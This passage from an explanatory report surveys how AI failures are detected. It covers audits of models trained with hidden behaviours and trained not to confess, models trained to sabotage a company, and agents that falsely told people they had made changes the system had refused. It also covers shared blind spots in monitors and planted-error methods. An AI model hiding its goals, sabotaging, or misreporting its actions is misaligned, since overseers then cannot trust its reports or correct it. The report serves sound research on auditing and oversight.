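| Retrieval | 34.6% | 45.1% | 8.8% |
| Planning | 26.9% | 25.4% | 9.6% |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 14.6% | 7.2% |

Tool-use errors include skipping a necessary tool and giving a tool the wrong input. Liu and colleagues suggest that these errors are hard to locate because the judge has to track the state of the outside system, whereas a reasoning error appears in the text.

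Even deciding whether an answer was wrong was difficult. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 70.6%, but a judge that called every answer wrong would have scored 64%. Three of the models named the right step an average of 29.9% of the time in records of up to five steps, but only 11.4% of the time in records of 11 or more. Showing those models one step at a time raised their overall average from 24.3% to 36.6%, but used almost three times as much text.

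People and models seem to find different errors difficult. Before discussing their disagreements, the human annotators agreed on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases overall and in 85.4% of tool-use tasks, their highest figure. Unlike the models, they had the correct answer and a worked solution. The models' low scores on tool use may therefore have more to do with the information they had than with how well hidden the errors were.

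The selection of records also limits what these rates can show. To exclude trivial cases, Liu and colleagues removed every record on which four language models agreed completely. That would also remove any errors that fooled all four models in the same way, which are the errors a team relying on AI judges most needs to know about.

### Auditors searching for hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an auditor can find a fault without knowing what to look for. The researchers trained 56 versions of the Llama 3.3 70B model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16 attempts at each model. In each attempt, it questioned the model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess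 described the hidden behaviour.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best of 12 additional tools raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a second model wrote many document openings, and the target model continued them outside the usual chat format.

Another tool gave the auditor summaries of conversations from Petri, a program that puts a model through a range of scenarios. It had opposite effects on two of the behaviours:

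| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 attempts | 37 of 64 attempts |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 attempts | 41 of 64 attempts |

The second behaviour is much harder to find than the first with chat alone but slightly easier with the summaries, so the ranking of these two failures by detectability reverses when the auditor changes tools. The contrast between tools can be even greater for a single behaviour. In one group of models, the auditor found a bias against regulating AI in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with either of two other tools.

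The training method also affected how hard the behaviour was to detect. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. This training removed most confessions, which are the most obvious sign of a hidden behaviour, but left the behaviour in place.

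A tool can also produce useful evidence that the auditor misreads. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery. Another tool, which adjusted the target's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The adjusted models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor pursued those instead.

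AuditBench does not measure false accusations, because every model has a hidden behaviour and the auditor always gets ten guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

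### Estimating the errors that nobody found

In all of these tests, the researchers knew how many faults there were, but a company that reviews its own product's work does not know the total. If its reviewers have logged 50 errors, the company cannot tell from the log alone whether they missed five or 500, because the log contains only the errors they caught.

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their method, capture-recapture, also works with errors. Two reviewers check the same work separately. The first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, or half. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding all the other errors, those 30 are half of the total:

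estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about ten of the estimated 60 remain unseen. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and the second's is 30 out of 60, or 50%. The estimate of 60 is rough because the numbers are small. The usual formula for the uncertainty gives a range of about 50 to 70 errors in total, so between zero and 20 could be unseen.

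The capture-recapture method assumes that one reviewer finding an error does not make the other any more or less likely to find it. This is usually false, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors and overlook the same subtle ones. Suppose a piece of work has 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each obvious error and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one. On average, each reviewer finds 45 errors, and 32.5 of these are found by both. The method then estimates a total of 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 errors, when there are 100. Together the reviewers found 57.5, so they would think they had missed about five errors when they had missed 42.5.

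If a safety measure then removes 40 of the obvious errors, each reviewer finds 13 errors on average, with 6.9 on both lists, and the estimate falls to about 24, although 60 errors remain. The measure has cut errors by 40%, but the estimate has dropped by about 60%. Capture-recapture would therefore exaggerate the benefit of measures that leave subtle errors behind.

The estimate will instead be too high if one reviewer concentrates on citations and the other on arithmetic, because few errors will be on both lists. Mistaken reports of errors also raise the estimate, because two reviewers seldom make the same mistake.

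Shared blind spots are even more damaging when a safety case relies on several checks to back each other up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the failures always coincide. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques' weaknesses are shared.

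Two checks are much more likely to fail together if even a small share of their failures have a common cause. A process might have two of the shutdown valves above, each tested once a year and each able to stop the process alone. By Vatn's formulas, both would be broken in about one emergency in 39,000 if they failed independently. If a common cause, such as bad maintenance, accounts for 10% of each valve's hidden failures, this rises to about one in 2,200. Two reviewers built on the same language model probably share far more than 10% of their mistakes, so it helps to pair an AI reviewer with a different kind of check.

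### Planting errors

Developers can estimate the total number of errors by planting some themselves, much as airports insert test images into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%. If they also find 24 real errors, the real total is about 24 / 0.6, or 40, provided that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. But developers can plant only the kinds of errors they have thought of, so the measured catch rate will usually be too high.

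A team needs many planted errors to show that a check is very reliable. If its reviewers catch 30 out of 30 planted errors, the team can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 10% of errors of that kind. To show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, the team would need about 300 planted errors and no misses.

Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, planted misleading records in simulated companies and gave 19 current models ordinary office tasks. In one task, a support ticket was marked as solved, but planted chat messages falsely said that someone had reopened it. The models reported the false status in 47 of 57 runs. The researchers recorded whether each model had read the planted text, so that models that never saw it would not get credit for resisting it. Some tasks had a harmless version,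 in which the suspicious claim was true, to catch models that refused everything.

The models committed at least one violation in 918 of the 2,304 runs that ended with an answer, or 40%. In the largest group, 290 runs, the model made false claims about what it had done or what the records contained. Typically, the system refused a change and the model then told a customer or colleague that it had made the change. Someone who reads only that message sees no sign of a problem, but the record of the model's actions shows the refusal. Code selected the suspicious runs and a person confirmed each one, so the count omits any violation that the code did not anticipate.

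Planted errors can also go undetected for reasons unrelated to how subtle they are. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in financial documents and had an early-stage system of AI agents audit them. Over 220 runs, their monitors could not distinguish the documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in the connections between the system's parts obscured every other signal. In a system like this, fixing the frequent faults first should make the subtle errors easier to detect.

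They also sorted the monitors' findings with a method adapted from FMEA, which replaced the detection rating with the breadth of a failure's impact. This change is reasonable for deciding which known problems to fix first, but the method can't rank failures that the monitors missed.

### Reading users' reactions

Users' reactions to a product can reveal failures that nobody thought to plant. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was worsening, then judge whether ChatGPT had contributed. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking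 or making a backup. The model judging the conversation could identify the mistake only because the user came back to complain.

By then the data had gone, so in FMEA terms this failure counts as missed. Finding it still helps OpenAI prevent the next one.

A twofold difference helps in deciding where to look, but most violations are still elsewhere. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation. They would account for only about 18% of conversations with violations, and the other 82% would show no such sign. Users also react only to what bothers them, and someone given a flattering answer or a convincing false citation may leave satisfied. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found problems the users did not seem to have noticed, and that stronger models made better judges, but the search still started from the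 user's mood.

To estimate how many failures go undetected, a company also needs to check a random sample of conversations in which nobody complained, using better tools and more time than its users have. The Sydney pharmacists checked drug charts in a similar way.

### A sample of measured detection rates

The table gives detection rates from several of the studies and names the detector in each row. The percentage ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published counts. They allow for chance but not for flaws in a study's design.

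| Failure | Detector | Share detected | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call that returns an explicit error | AI agents (Kraishan) | 91.3% | Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of fault-free trials |
| Tool call that returns a wrong value | AI agents (Kraishan) | 58.8% | About 44% if false alarms inflated only this figure |
| Agent fault that leaves the answer looking correct | Scoring the answer (*Fidelity Is Not Enough*) | 0 of 50 | 0% to 7% |
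| The same 50 faults | Software that reads the agent's record (*Fidelity Is Not Enough*) | 50 of 50 | 93% to 100%, for planted faults only |
| Error in an agent's use of tools | Gemini 2.5 Pro, naming the step (Liu and colleagues) | 15 of 103 | 9% to 23%; counts inferred from percentages |
| Hidden habit of agreeing with users who are wrong | Claude Haiku 4.5, chat only (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 17 of 64 | 17% to 39%, or wider, as only four models had the habit |
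| Planted error in an AI's rating of a teaching video | Human experts (*EduPanel*) | 44% | Experts also objected to 10% of correct ratings |
| Wrong program from a model trained to pass two easy tests | Students with ten minutes (Wen and colleagues) | 52.1% | Only ten students took part |
| Prescribing error that software helped to cause | Ward staff (Westbrook and colleagues) | 66 of 493 | 11% to 17%; probably too high, as auditors missed believable wrong choices |
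| Serious error of the same kind | Ward staff (Westbrook and colleagues) | 3 of 11 | 10% to 57% |

The third and fourth rows show how much the detector matters, so it makes sense to compare only rows with the same detector, such as the first two.

A team could replace the 1-to-10 detection rating in its FMEA with a row like these, after measuring the rate with its own reviewers and deadline. It would need a large enough sample of errors. The last row is based on only 11 serious errors, so the hospitals could not tell whether their staff were catching one in ten or more than half.
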